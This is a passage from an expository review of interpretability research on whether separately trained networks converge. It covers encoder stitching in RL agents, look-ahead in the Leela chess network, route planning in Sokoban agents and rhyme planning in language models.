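SAPS, a later method from the same group, works on ordinary agents that are already trained. In *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) use matching pictures to fit a map τ(x) = Rx + b from one encoder's output to the form the other agent's controller takes as input. The table shows average scores for driving on green grass with encoders that were also trained on green grass.

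| Controller trained on | Joined directly | R3L | SAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green grass, another seed | 175 | 781 | 822 |
| Red grass | 167 | 787 | 786 |
| Blue grass | −4 | 794 | 829 |
| Green grass, driving slowly | 148 | 268 | 764 |

With SAPS, most of the combined agents drove about as well as undivided ones. The slow-driving combinations did worse than an undivided slow-driving agent, which scored 996, and their scores varied widely. With R3L, even the undivided agents did poorly on this task, scoring 624.

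Alignment raised the average cosine similarity between the two encoders' outputs for matching pictures from 0.23–0.30 to 0.92–0.99. The comparison left out mismatched pictures of the same track, whose outputs could also be similar. The driving scores are better evidence that the encoders share usable information.

Stitching worked much less well in other games. In LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, undivided agents scored 221 on a white background. Combinations made with SAPS averaged 19, compared with −413 for direct joining. In Pong, undivided R3L agents nearly always won by the maximum 21 points. One set of stitched agents averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 20, close to the largest possible on a scale from −21 to 21, so most of these games must have ended in a heavy win or a heavy loss. Ricciardi and colleagues suggest that small errors do more harm in Atari games such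 as Pong than in driving, where the car can correct its course.

The slow-driving results suggest that perception and task are partly separable. A controller from a slow-driving agent could use encoders from agents that had learned to drive at normal speed. Those encoders had never trained with a speed limit, so what the slow-driving agent had learned about the limit must have been in its controller. This resembles the maze network in which the cheese channels came before the layers that favoured the corner.

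This result supports only a limited conclusion, for two reasons. First, driving fast and driving slowly require much the same information, so training on either task would tend to preserve it. By contrast, an encoder from a CoinRun agent that had never learned to detect the coin could not support a controller that seeks coins. Second, the other task changes in these experiments removed or rearranged the controls, which alters how an agent acts but not what it pursues.

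The same method could help settle the case of the yellow line. An experimenter could join the encoder of an agent that prefers green lines to the controller of one that prefers red lines. If the combined agent preferred green, the difference in preference would probably come from how the agents detect the line. The anchors would have to include separate red and green lines, because a map fitted only to pictures of yellow lines could not distinguish the two signals.

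### Same task, different arrangement

The stitched agents all learned by the same method, PPO, which directly adjusts the probabilities of an agent's actions. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) compared PPO with DQN, which learns to estimate the future reward from each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. They trained one network with each method to solve the same maze, and the two networks had the same design up to their output layers.

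A two-by-two grid with the goal in the top-right corner illustrates what the researchers looked for. The top-left and bottom-right squares are mirror images, each one step from the goal, but the first requires a move right and the second a move up. A network could represent the two squares alike because of their place in the task, or differently because they require different moves.

In the larger maze, the DQN network formed similar representations of mirror-image positions, while the PPO network formed similar representations of positions with the same best move. Only 5 per cent of the pairs with the same best move were equivalent by symmetry, so the maze's symmetry does not explain the PPO result. A third method, Deep SARSA, estimates future reward as DQN does but collects its experience as PPO does. Its network resembled the DQN network, which suggests that the learning objective matters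 more here than how the agent gathers data.

So two agents can reach the same goal but arrange the same situations differently in their internal representations. A comparison of nearest neighbours might therefore show little agreement between them even though they pursue the same goal. The difference can still matter in a new task. When Halvagal and colleagues moved agents from one Atari game to another, earlier training generally helped DQN more than PPO, although they showed only that this benefit correlates with the type of representation.

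Training history can leave similar traces in networks that are not agents. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) compares 20 pairs of networks. The two networks in each pair had different training histories but then received the same further training. Their average accuracies were 98.6 and 98.5 per cent, but their representations remained measurably different and they disagreed on 2.7 per cent of predictions.

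### Agents that choose their own experience

Vision networks usually learn from a fixed set of pictures, whereas an agent's choices affect what it encounters next. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Han et al., 2026) shows how this can make an early difference between agents permanent.

In one example, an agent chooses between two options, S and E, and must encode three features in two dimensions, so some features have to overlap. After S, features 1 and 2 never occur together, so an agent that always chooses S can encode them along the same direction without causing errors. After E, they occur together half the time, and the overlap causes errors. With this encoding, the agent earns 0 from S and −0.5 from E on average, so it keeps avoiding E. If it had chosen E and adapted its encoding, it would have earned 0.5.

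An appendix to *From Plato to Aristotle*, by Shi and colleagues, uses this example to calculate how often two training runs would end with the same overlaps. It assumes that the encoding always fits the agent's current experience as well as possible. Each run then ends at S or E, depending on which side of a threshold its initial preference lies. If q is the probability of starting on the S side, two independent runs agree with probability

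q² + (1 − q)².

This is 0.5 when both sides are equally likely, and at most 0.8 whenever q is between 0.113 and 0.887. The same formula gives the chance that two agents agree in any two-way split. If half of all agents firmly preferred red lines and half green ones, two agents chosen at random would agree half the time.

In experiments with PPO agents, the outcome similarly depended on the starting point. Among agents with a two-dimensional bottleneck, only 4 of the 100 that initially leaned towards S ended up favouring E, compared with all 100 that initially leaned towards E. The two groups also developed different overlaps between features.

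But it would be misleading to say that these agents had different goals. They all learned from the same reward, and avoiding E makes sense for an agent whose encoding makes it do badly there. Someone who saw only the agents' choices might mistake a limit in an agent's encoding for a different goal.

When the bottleneck had 64 dimensions instead of two, every agent favoured E, whatever its initial preference. This fits the idea that greater capacity helps networks converge. But greater capacity would not necessarily lead to convergence in the yellow line case, because an agent that looks for red and one that looks for green can both solve every training maze.

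## Look-ahead in a chess network

Agents can make the same choices but plan differently. To compare their plans, researchers first need a network whose representations of its own future moves have been shown to influence its current move. Arghal and colleagues did not show this for their language model, but there is good evidence of it in a chess network.

### One position in, one move out

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess program built around a neural network. It normally combines the network with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many continuations before each move. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) left out this search and studied only the policy network, which receives a position and outputs a probability for every legal move. The original network also receives the seven previous positions, but Jenner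 and colleagues retrained it to do without them so they could alter a position without inventing a history for it. A program that plays with only a Leela policy network has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far better than most amateurs.

The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so every square has its own activations in every layer. It scores a move by combining the final activations of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on, called the target square. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which move information between squares. Each head computes 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, which determine how much information each square receives from every square.

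Strong play without search does not prove that the network looks ahead. Its training rewarded it for matching the moves that a search had preferred, however it arrived at them. Many good moves also have a recognisable shape. A knight that attacks two pieces at once (a fork) usually wins something, and a network could favour forks because of their geometry without working out what follows. If a network gives up a knight and delivers checkmate two turns later, an observer cannot tell from the moves alone whether the checkmate influenced the sacrifice. The network may have learned that such sacrifices tend to work and found the checkmate only once it was available.

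### A knight sacrifice

In one of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues used, White gives up a knight to deliver mate. "Move" here means one player's turn.

| Move | Player | What happens | Target square |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | White | The knight gives check | g6 |
| Second | Black | A pawn takes the knight, the only reply | g6 |
| Third | White | The rook gives checkmate | h4 |

Without the third move, the first just loses a knight. If the network chooses the sacrifice because of the mate, it must have information about the rook's move before the knight moves. Jenner and colleagues guessed that this information would be in the activations for h4, because the network's final step reads each move from the squares involved.

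To test this, the researchers needed positions that simple rules do not solve. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move and a known best line of at least three moves. They discarded every puzzle in which a much smaller Leela network gave more than 10 per cent probability to any of the player's correct moves, and every puzzle in which the full network gave less than 50 per cent to any of them. They also required the small network to give at least 50 per cent to the opponent's reply, since otherwise nobody could predict the third move. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5 per cent.

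For each puzzle, they made a second version of the position by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They picked changes that cut the full network's probability for the right move to less than 10 per cent but hardly affected the small network. In the knight puzzle, the change was on h6, on the file the rook needs. They then patched activations from the altered position into a run on the original, one square and one layer at a time.

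In the early layers, this patching did the most damage at the altered square, the only place where the two inputs differ. In the late layers, it did the most at the first move's target square, where the network reads off its answer. In between, patching the third move's target square had an unusually large effect. At layer 10, it reduced the log odds of the right move by an average of 1.88. Jenner and colleagues also recorded the largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle, which averaged only 0.55.

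The log odds of a move with probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). Subtracting 1.88 from the log odds divides the odds by e^1.88, or about 6.6, and subtracting 0.55 divides them by about 1.7. The resulting change in probability depends on the initial probability.

| Probability before patching | After a reduction of 0.55 | After a reduction of 1.88 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37% | 13% |
| 90% | 84% | 58% |
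| 99% | 98% | 94% |

An average reduction of 1.88 is therefore enough to overturn a close decision but not a confident one.

The opponent's reply had no comparable effect in puzzles where it landed on a different square from the other moves. Jenner and colleagues do not know why, but they suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation, or that removing the opponent's best reply does not make the first move any worse.

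### From the third move back to the first

The information on h4 has to reach g6 to affect the choice of the knight move. Jenner and colleagues patched the network's 360 attention heads one at a time, and L12H12, a head in layer 12, had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8 per cent of puzzles, its largest weight passed information from the third move's target square to the first move's.

Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would take a probability from 50 to 18 per cent. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. The network computes about 1.5 million such weights for each position, so it is remarkable that one can matter this much. In most puzzles the log odds fell by less than 1.5, so L12H12 is probably not the only route.

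Other heads seem to help compute the consequences of the third move. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads whose weights match how a knight, bishop or rook moves. In puzzles with lines longer than three moves, they stopped the heads for the relevant piece from passing on information from the third move's target square. The log odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

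Finally, they trained a probe to find the third move's target square. It copies the way an attention head computes its weights, giving each square y the score

h_yᵀUᵀVh₁ + c,

where h_y is the list of activations at y, h₁ is the list at the first move's target square, and U, V and c are fitted. The square with the highest score is the prediction. After layer 12, the probe was right in 92 per cent of puzzles it had not trained on, compared with 15 per cent for a network with random weights. A second probe of the same form then predicts which square the piece comes from.

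Together, the patching and the probe make a good case that Leela has a plan representation in these positions.

### What the puzzles leave out

Jenner and colleagues chose the puzzles and the altered positions to bring out sophisticated computation. Their results therefore show that the network can look ahead, but not how often it does so in ordinary games.

The selection also favoured sacrifices. The first two moves land on the same square in 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 per cent of the original ones. When they land on different squares, most of the effects are weaker, and zeroing the crucial weight in L12H12 has less effect than zeroing the others.

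The experiments also do not show how the network arrives at the third move. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a study of a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, makes the same criticism of the chess research, describing it as a study of particular mechanisms rather than the whole algorithm.

Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead but did not test for search, because they followed only one line of play in each puzzle. Look-ahead means using representations of future moves to choose the current one. Search also involves comparing several lines, as when a player works out what follows from a knight move and from a queen move before choosing between them.

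### Longer lines and rival lines

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) tested the same network on longer puzzles and reported that it considers up to seven moves. This count includes the move the network is about to make, so the seventh move is the player's fourth. The evidence is weaker for later moves. Probes predicted the seventh move's target square more accurately than probes of a random network did, but their accuracy was low.

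The results also depend heavily on which moves land on the same square. Cruz labels each puzzle with one digit per move, repeating a digit when a square repeats. The knight puzzle is 112, because the first two moves land on g6 and the third lands elsewhere. L12H12 mattered most in puzzles of this type. In puzzles of type 123, where all three squares differ, no single head mattered much.

In longer puzzles, L12H12 also seems to carry information from the fifth move's target square to the first move's. Patching the fifth move's square had a strong effect in 11223 puzzles, where the third and fourth moves land on the same square and the fifth lands elsewhere. This is the pattern of the knight puzzle, two turns later. Patching had almost no effect in 11233 puzzles, where the fifth move lands on the same square as the fourth. Cruz infers that the network reuses a general mechanism that responds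 to a pattern of moves wherever it occurs in the line. Such reuse counts against the idea that the network has memorised separate tricks for separate depths. But a mechanism that works only for certain patterns is not a general ability to calculate, and Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

To test whether the network considers more than one line, Cruz collected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, to which the network gave roughly equal probabilities of about one half. Patching the target square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line. Future moves from both lines therefore affect the decision.

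This is not yet clear evidence of search, because the probabilities of all legal moves must add up to one. Anything that lowers one move's score therefore raises the probability of the others, even if no part of the network has compared them. Cruz also found that L12H12 carried information back separately within each of the two lines.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar separation in BT4, a newer and larger Leela network. The study broke BT4's computation down into sparse features and listed the 100 that most influenced each of its top two moves. On average, the two lists shared only 7 per cent of their combined features, and less than 2 per cent in positions where BT4 strongly preferred one move. Both networks may therefore evaluate candidate moves side by side and compare them only at the output. That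 would be a weak form of search, since what the network computes about one line would not affect how far it explores another.

### Finding one move and playing another

The network sometimes finds the right move and then plays a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the network's output stage to its intermediate layers, a technique called the logit lens, to see which move it would choose if it stopped there. They call a puzzle forgotten if the right move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not at the end. Using the filters of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

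With so many layers, an intermediate one might favour the right move by luck, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. The results were similar. The third move's target square again had an unusually large effect in the middle layers. Setting the crucial weight in L12H12 to zero again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. Probes found the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles. In 63.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the right move was still ahead after the last layer's attention step and lost its lead only in the processing that follows.

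The right line involved a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of these puzzles, while the network chose a quiet move in 68.3 per cent. Sandmann and colleagues suspect a learned prior for safe play, a tendency that helps in most positions but misleads in a few. They measured it with the handwritten evaluation terms of an older chess program, Stockfish 8, which score such things as the safety of each king. For each term c, they calculated how much a layer's preferred moves would change it on average:

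Δc = Σ_m π(m) · [c(position after m) − c(current position)],

where π(m) is the probability the layer gives to move m. Early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats, while late layers put more weight on the player's own safety.

They then steered the network at layer 13 so that it put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent, although the network now failed some puzzles it had previously solved.

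Steering in random directions helped much less, which supports the explanation. But steering toward aggressive play also solved 34.4 per cent of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, where there was no forgotten solution to recover. The right move in a puzzle is often aggressive, so this steering should improve the network's score even if a preference for safety did not cause every mistake. The 71.7 per cent may therefore overstate how many puzzles the network forgot because of that preference.

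Training does not seem to have taught the network to play the quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training targets on the forgotten puzzles. On average, the search put 93.1 per cent of its weight on the right move, so the training objective would have favoured the solution if these positions had come up. The network's other main output, an estimate of who will win, also rated the position after the right move higher in 97.0 per cent of cases.

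The forgotten puzzles show that reading a network's plans is not always enough to predict its behaviour. An experimenter who decoded the third move in one of them might find a checkmate and expect the sacrifice that leads to it, but the network would play something else. The represented line still influences the choice, though too weakly to decide it. In one forgotten puzzle, setting the weight in L12H12 to zero lowered the probability of the right move from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent. Two networks could therefore represent the same plan but act differently because one has a stronger preference for safety.

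### Do other chess networks look ahead in the same way?

In their experiments on how look-ahead influences moves, Jenner and colleagues, Cruz, and Sandmann and colleagues all used the same network, in either its original or its retrained version. Their agreement makes the findings about that network more reliable, but it is not evidence of convergence.

Sandmann and colleagues checked several other Leela networks of different widths and depths for forgotten puzzles and found them in every one. These networks also find solutions in intermediate layers but then fail to play them, though this does not show that they find them by the same look-ahead. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), which reports further training of BT4, likewise notes that the findings about overridden moves come from a smaller network.

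In the closest thing to a replication, Lin and colleagues describe BT4 solving what appears to be the same knight puzzle. Features for a rook attack were active on h4, and later features carried this information to g6. This matches the route that Jenner and colleagues found, even though BT4 has 32 attention heads per layer and their network has 24. However, a single position does not show how often BT4 looks ahead or whether a head like L12H12 is as important in BT4.

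Even a full replication in BT4 could result in large part from the design the two networks share. Both have one token per square and compute the output for each move from the tokens for its starting and target squares, which encourages them to represent a future move on those squares. Lin and colleagues found that the features that contribute to a move become concentrated on its starting and target squares in the later layers, and they link this to how the output works. A chess network that receives a list of moves, as the Othello transformers do, would provide a better test because its input would not have one token per square.

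Comparing networks with different training objectives would also help. *Chessformer* (2026) uses the same architecture for a network trained to play as well as possible and for Maia-3, which is trained to predict the move a human player of a given rating would make. Maia-3 is right 57.1 per cent of the time, and it should predict a blunder when that is the expected human move. If both networks represented the reply that refutes the blunder, they would share look-ahead but use it for different purposes. *Chessformer* leaves open how attention supports planning in these networks.

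In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) switched off each of the 128 attention heads in an eight-layer Maia-3 network while raising the rating it was set to imitate from 700 to 2500. For knight forks, the average depth of the heads that affected the move increased by 0.88 layers. The shift was about the same for moves that start a mate in one, two or three, although it might have been larger for longer mates if the deeper heads looked further ahead. Litman's measurements show where the network computes a move, but not whether it represents later moves.

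None of these studies compares the results of Jenner and colleagues' patching, attention and probe tests across two separately trained chess networks. They therefore do not show whether look-ahead converges, even between networks that differ only in their random seed.

### Concepts and openings in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, on which Leela is modelled, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) trained probes that accurately predicted many human chess concepts from the network's activations. This is a form of convergence in information between a network and people. But these concepts mostly describe the current position, so a network could encode them without looking ahead.

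The study also tracked which openings, the first moves of a game, AlphaZero chose during training. Its knowledge of openings developed rapidly around the time many human concepts became predictable from its activations.

If repeated training runs produce networks that encode the same concepts, those networks have some of the same information about a position. A shared preference for an opening seems closer to a shared goal, but it could simply reflect which moves are best. Different preferences would be weak evidence of different goals, because several openings may be about equally good, and two networks that both play to win could still prefer different ones. Self-play could magnify a small early difference, since each network trains on games it played itself.

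### Looking ahead in order to lose

Lin and colleagues describe a position in which the opponent's queen and rook threaten checkmate on h7. BT4 moves a knight to defend that square. Its features first represent that the knight could defend h7, then carry this information back to the square the knight will move to.

A network trained to lose at chess would need the same information. To avoid defending h7, it would have to detect the threat and identify the knight move that prevents it. It could use similar heads to carry this information back, but the information would lower the defensive move's score instead of raising it. An experimenter who compared only the look-ahead might find close agreement between two networks with opposite goals.

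The knight sacrifice on g6 shows the reverse problem. A network trained to lose might also play it, because it gives up a knight, and then avoid the rook's move to h4, which gives mate. Only the network trained to win would be planning to follow the sacrifice with the rook's move. Their representations of h4 might not reveal this difference, since both networks have to represent that the rook's move is mate. The experimenter would also have to find out whether that information makes each network more or less likely to play the rook's move.

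## Plans in Sokoban agents and language models

The detailed evidence of look-ahead in chess comes from essentially one network. But researchers have looked for plans in many networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban or write rhymed couplets, so we can begin to compare their plans.

In Sokoban, a player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. Walking into a box pushes it one square, unless a wall or another box is on the far side. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner that isn't a target stays there and the level is lost. The version used to train networks has four boxes and four targets on an 8-by-8 grid.

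In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a network for such tasks. Each layer's memory is laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square. Small filters update each square's numbers using those of its neighbours. A DRC(D,N) has D layers and runs through them N times, or N ticks, before each move. Nothing in the design simulates the game or compares possible moves. Training only rewards the network for putting boxes on targets and finishing levels, with a small penalty for each step. Even so, the network solves more levels when it is made to stand still for a few steps first, as if it used the time to plan.

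### Reading a route square by square

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a DRC(3,3) agent that solved 97.3 per cent of the levels in a test set. They guessed that it would plan in terms of single squares, so they labelled each square with the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each label was up, down, left, right or never. The researchers could assign the labels only after the agent had finished the level, because they depended on its later moves.

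They then trained linear probes that received only the 32 activations for the square in question. They measured the probes' accuracy by F1, which is high only if a probe finds most of the squares with a given label and is rarely wrong when it applies that label. In the second layer, the probes for box pushes scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for each of the four directions. A baseline probe that received the contents of the square and its eight neighbours scored only 0.40 to 0.42. This is a fairer baseline than a probe that receives the contents of the square alone, which reveal little.

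Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores a list of its next ten actions. Probes given a whole layer predicted these actions only slightly better than probes given the board. The plan therefore resembles a map covered in arrows more than a list of moves. An experimenter who tested only for a list, as in the decoder experiment with the language model on a text grid, could have missed this plan.

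When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the routes they decoded predicted its later behavior more and more accurately. In their examples, several routes grow at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets, and sometimes change after running into an obstacle. During training, the routes became readable at about the time the agent began to benefit from standing still.

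### Sending the agent the long way round

To test whether the agent follows these routes, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which it could walk a short or a long route to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route to a target. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations of squares on the short route, and the direction for the first step of the long route to the square where that route begins. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route. Results for random directions of similar size are in brackets.

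| Route changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | 94.6% (33.7%) | 90.1% (29.8%) | 98.8% (27.8%) |
| Box's | 56.2% (31.5%) | 72.7% (30.9%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

The researchers marked only the start of the long route, so the agent had to work out the rest. Another possible explanation is that adding the "never" direction made the short route look blocked, much as subtracting the cheese vector seemed to hide the cheese. Wall squares also carry the label "never", because the agent cannot step on them.

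*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that is less open to this objection. The researchers trained their own DRC(3,3) and tested it on hard levels. At a square with a box, they raised the probe's score for one direction and set its scores for all other labels to zero. The box went the new way in 49.3 per cent of cases. In many of the failures, the new move would have stranded the box. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without stranding the box, the figure rose to 82.5 per cent. The represented route therefore influences the agent, but the rest of the network can override it. When the researchers stopped intervening, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it.

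Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the agent sometimes walks in circles before making a push it cannot undo. Its decoded plan changes 60 per cent faster while it circles than at other times, which suggests that it has learned to make time for planning.

### Networks of other shapes

In an appendix, Bush and colleagues repeated their tests on a DRC(1,9) and a DRC(9,1). Like the DRC(3,3), both perform nine layer applications per move, but the DRC(1,9) applies one layer nine times and the DRC(9,1) applies nine layers once each.

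| | DRC(3,3) | DRC(1,9) | DRC(9,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 250 million | 100 million | 100 million |
| New levels solved | 97.3% | 84.9% | 94.2% |
| Layers with readable box routes | all 3 | its only layer | 6 to 8 |
| Layers with readable agent routes | all 3 | its only layer | 8 and 9 |

Both additional networks encode the routes at the corresponding squares, improve them when given more time, and change course after the same kind of intervention. But five steps of standing still let the DRC(9,1) solve a further 5.3 per cent of medium-difficulty levels, and the DRC(1,9) only 0.8 per cent, which is weak evidence that the latter uses the time. In the DRC(9,1), Bush and colleagues had to multiply the added directions by four. Changing a box's route worked much better at layer 6 than at layer 8, although the probes were somewhat more accurate at layer 8. Bush and colleagues suggest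 that the network determines the route at layer 6 and that later layers only retain it. Someone who applied the best method for one DRC to another without adjusting it could easily conclude that the second had no plan.

They also found preliminary evidence of plans in a ResNet, which has no memory and passes each board once through 24 blocks of layers. Probes decoded the boxes' routes more accurately up to about the tenth block and the agent's routes up to about the sixteenth, as if the network first planned where to push the boxes and then how to get behind them. Yet interventions worked very well at the first block, where the probes were less accurate. Taufeeque and colleagues also report a plan representation that influences behaviour in a ResNet. The evidence therefore extends beyond DRCs, but all these networks are convolutional and keep separate activations for each square.

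### How a path grows

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* examines the inner workings of the network that Taufeeque and colleagues trained, and finds that an experimenter can read the plan without probes. Of the 96 channels in the network's hidden state, 59 hold parts of a path. High activity in a "box right" channel at a given square means that a box there will move right.

When a box can reach its target by going either down and then right or right and then down, the network chooses one of the two routes.

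1. Filters that read the picture start short pieces of path next to the box and the target, in both the "down" and the "right" channels.
2. Other filters, called plan extension kernels, copy this activity one square further at each update. Some extend a path forward from the box, and others extend it backward from the target. Weaker kernels pass activity from "down" to "right" or the reverse, so a path mostly turns where it cannot go straight on.
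3. Walls and targets contribute negative values, which stop a path from running through them.
4. If a path reaches a dead end, the same kernels carry the negative values back along it and erase it.
5. Where two paths leave the same square in different directions, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger remains. When the researchers set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active.
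6. A further set of channels picks out the direction at the agent's own square and passes it to the output.

Some channels store moves for later and are exempt from the suppression in step 5. This lets the network plan to push one box right across a square and later push another box down across the same square.

Two experiments support this account. Erasing what 37 randomly chosen path channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 41.3 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the 37 channels that hold no path. In a 40-by-40 level, far larger than any in training, the path faded after 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying the plan extension kernels by 1.4 kept the path from fading, and the agent solved the level.

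The account also explains why the agent takes short routes. Training penalizes each step, but the path channels do not record a path's length. The agent usually chooses the shorter path because that path's two ends meet sooner. The researchers used this timing effect to make the agent choose the longer of two routes. The preference for short routes looks like part of the agent's goal but comes from the timing of its computation, so searching for a feature that represents "short" would not find it.

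### Did the Sokoban networks converge?

Bush and colleagues and Taufeeque and colleagues agree that the network builds routes from both ends and improves them with time. They first disagreed about whether this is search. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network holds rival plans at the same time or assigns each a value, and concluded with low confidence that it does not search. Bush and colleagues inferred from the revised routes that it does evaluate its plans. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* comes closer to their view, since it finds rival paths side by side and a mechanism that chooses between them. But the mechanism chooses the path with stronger activity, which is only loosely a judgement about outcomes. Adrià Garriga-Alonso is an author of all three papers, so the agreement between them is less independent than it looks.

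The best evidence of convergence comes from training the same DRC(3,3) with other random seeds. In each of five networks, an automatic method found 28 to 38 channels that hold plans, 21 to 31 of them for boxes and six to eight for the agent. All five networks had kernels that extend paths forward and backward, and most of them clearly showed the mutual suppression. These separately trained networks therefore learned the same kind of representation and much the same algorithm.

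Their shared design probably explains much of this similarity. A convolutional filter that works at one square works at all of them, as with the cheese-tracking channels of the maze network. The automatic method also looked only for channels that predict moves in one of four directions, so it could not have found a plan in another format. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* warns that a transformer might learn a different algorithm.

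### A rhyme chosen before the line

Language models are transformers that produce text one token at a time. To end a line on a rhyme, a model could write until the line is nearly over and then pick a word that fits, or it could choose the rhyme early and write towards it.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) retells the case, in which the model received a first line ending in "grab it" and completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model ended the line with "habit" much more often, and the words before it changed too, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". When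 they inserted a feature for "green", the model ended the line with that word even though it does not rhyme.

These were a few examples from one closed model, and the method required training a second, expensive network to break the activations down into features. Maar and colleagues wanted a test that would work on any open model, and they applied theirs to 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. Most of the models came in pairs, with an original version and a version further trained to follow instructions.

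They collected 105 first lines for each of ten rhymes, such as -ight and -ing. Using 85 lines per rhyme, they computed a steering vector for each pair of rhymes by taking the average difference between the two rhymes' activations at a single token near the end of the first line. They added 1.5 times this vector at that token only, in whichever layer worked best, and had the model write 50 second lines for each of the remaining 20 first lines.

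Nearly every model then produced the new rhyme about as often as it normally produced the right one. The clear exceptions were the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which rhymed poorly anyway.

A changed rhyme does not show that the model wrote towards it, so Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model complete the second line. Without the first line, a model has no reason to rhyme "And stood for years, enduring every" with "brick". If it still adds "trick" more often than chance predicts, the earlier words in the line must lead to that rhyme. In all 23 models, lines led to their own rhyme more often than chance. Steered lines led to the new rhyme about as often as normal lines led to the old one. In one example, Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when steered towards an -ight rhyme, it wrote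 "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

In a similar test with questions, steering the models towards a different noun changed the article they wrote before the noun. When the answer was "an eye", for example, steering towards "heart" made them write "a" more often and "an" less often.

### What the vector changes

Maar and colleagues could steer every model's rhyme with a vector applied at the last word of the first line, usually in the early layers. But a vector applied there may simply change which word the model processes as the end of that line. If a model processed "brick" as "rain", it would rhyme the next line with "rain" whether or not it planned ahead. Changes in the words leading up to the rhyme are therefore better evidence of planning than a change in the rhyme itself.

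The line break is a better place to look for a plan because it has no sound of its own. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer these two models between the rhyming words "light" and "night", they shifted the probability of a word by at most 20 per cent in the smaller model and 50 per cent in the larger. The two models seem to plan mainly a rhyme sound, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku had apparently planned a specific word.

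Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two positions in 14 models. They took pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and patched activations from one run into the other. The table shows, for some of the models, how often the second line rhymed with the other word after they replaced the activations at all layers for one token.

| Model | At the rhyme word | At the line break |
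|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

As with the text grids, replacing every layer is nearly the same as changing the prompt, so the high figures in the first column mostly show that a model can rhyme. Only Gemma 3 27B responded to replacement at the line break. Probes could still predict the coming rhyme from the line break in the largest model of every family, and the signal was generally stronger in larger models. Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B therefore have the information at the line break but do not appear to use it. They attend back to the rhyme word instead.

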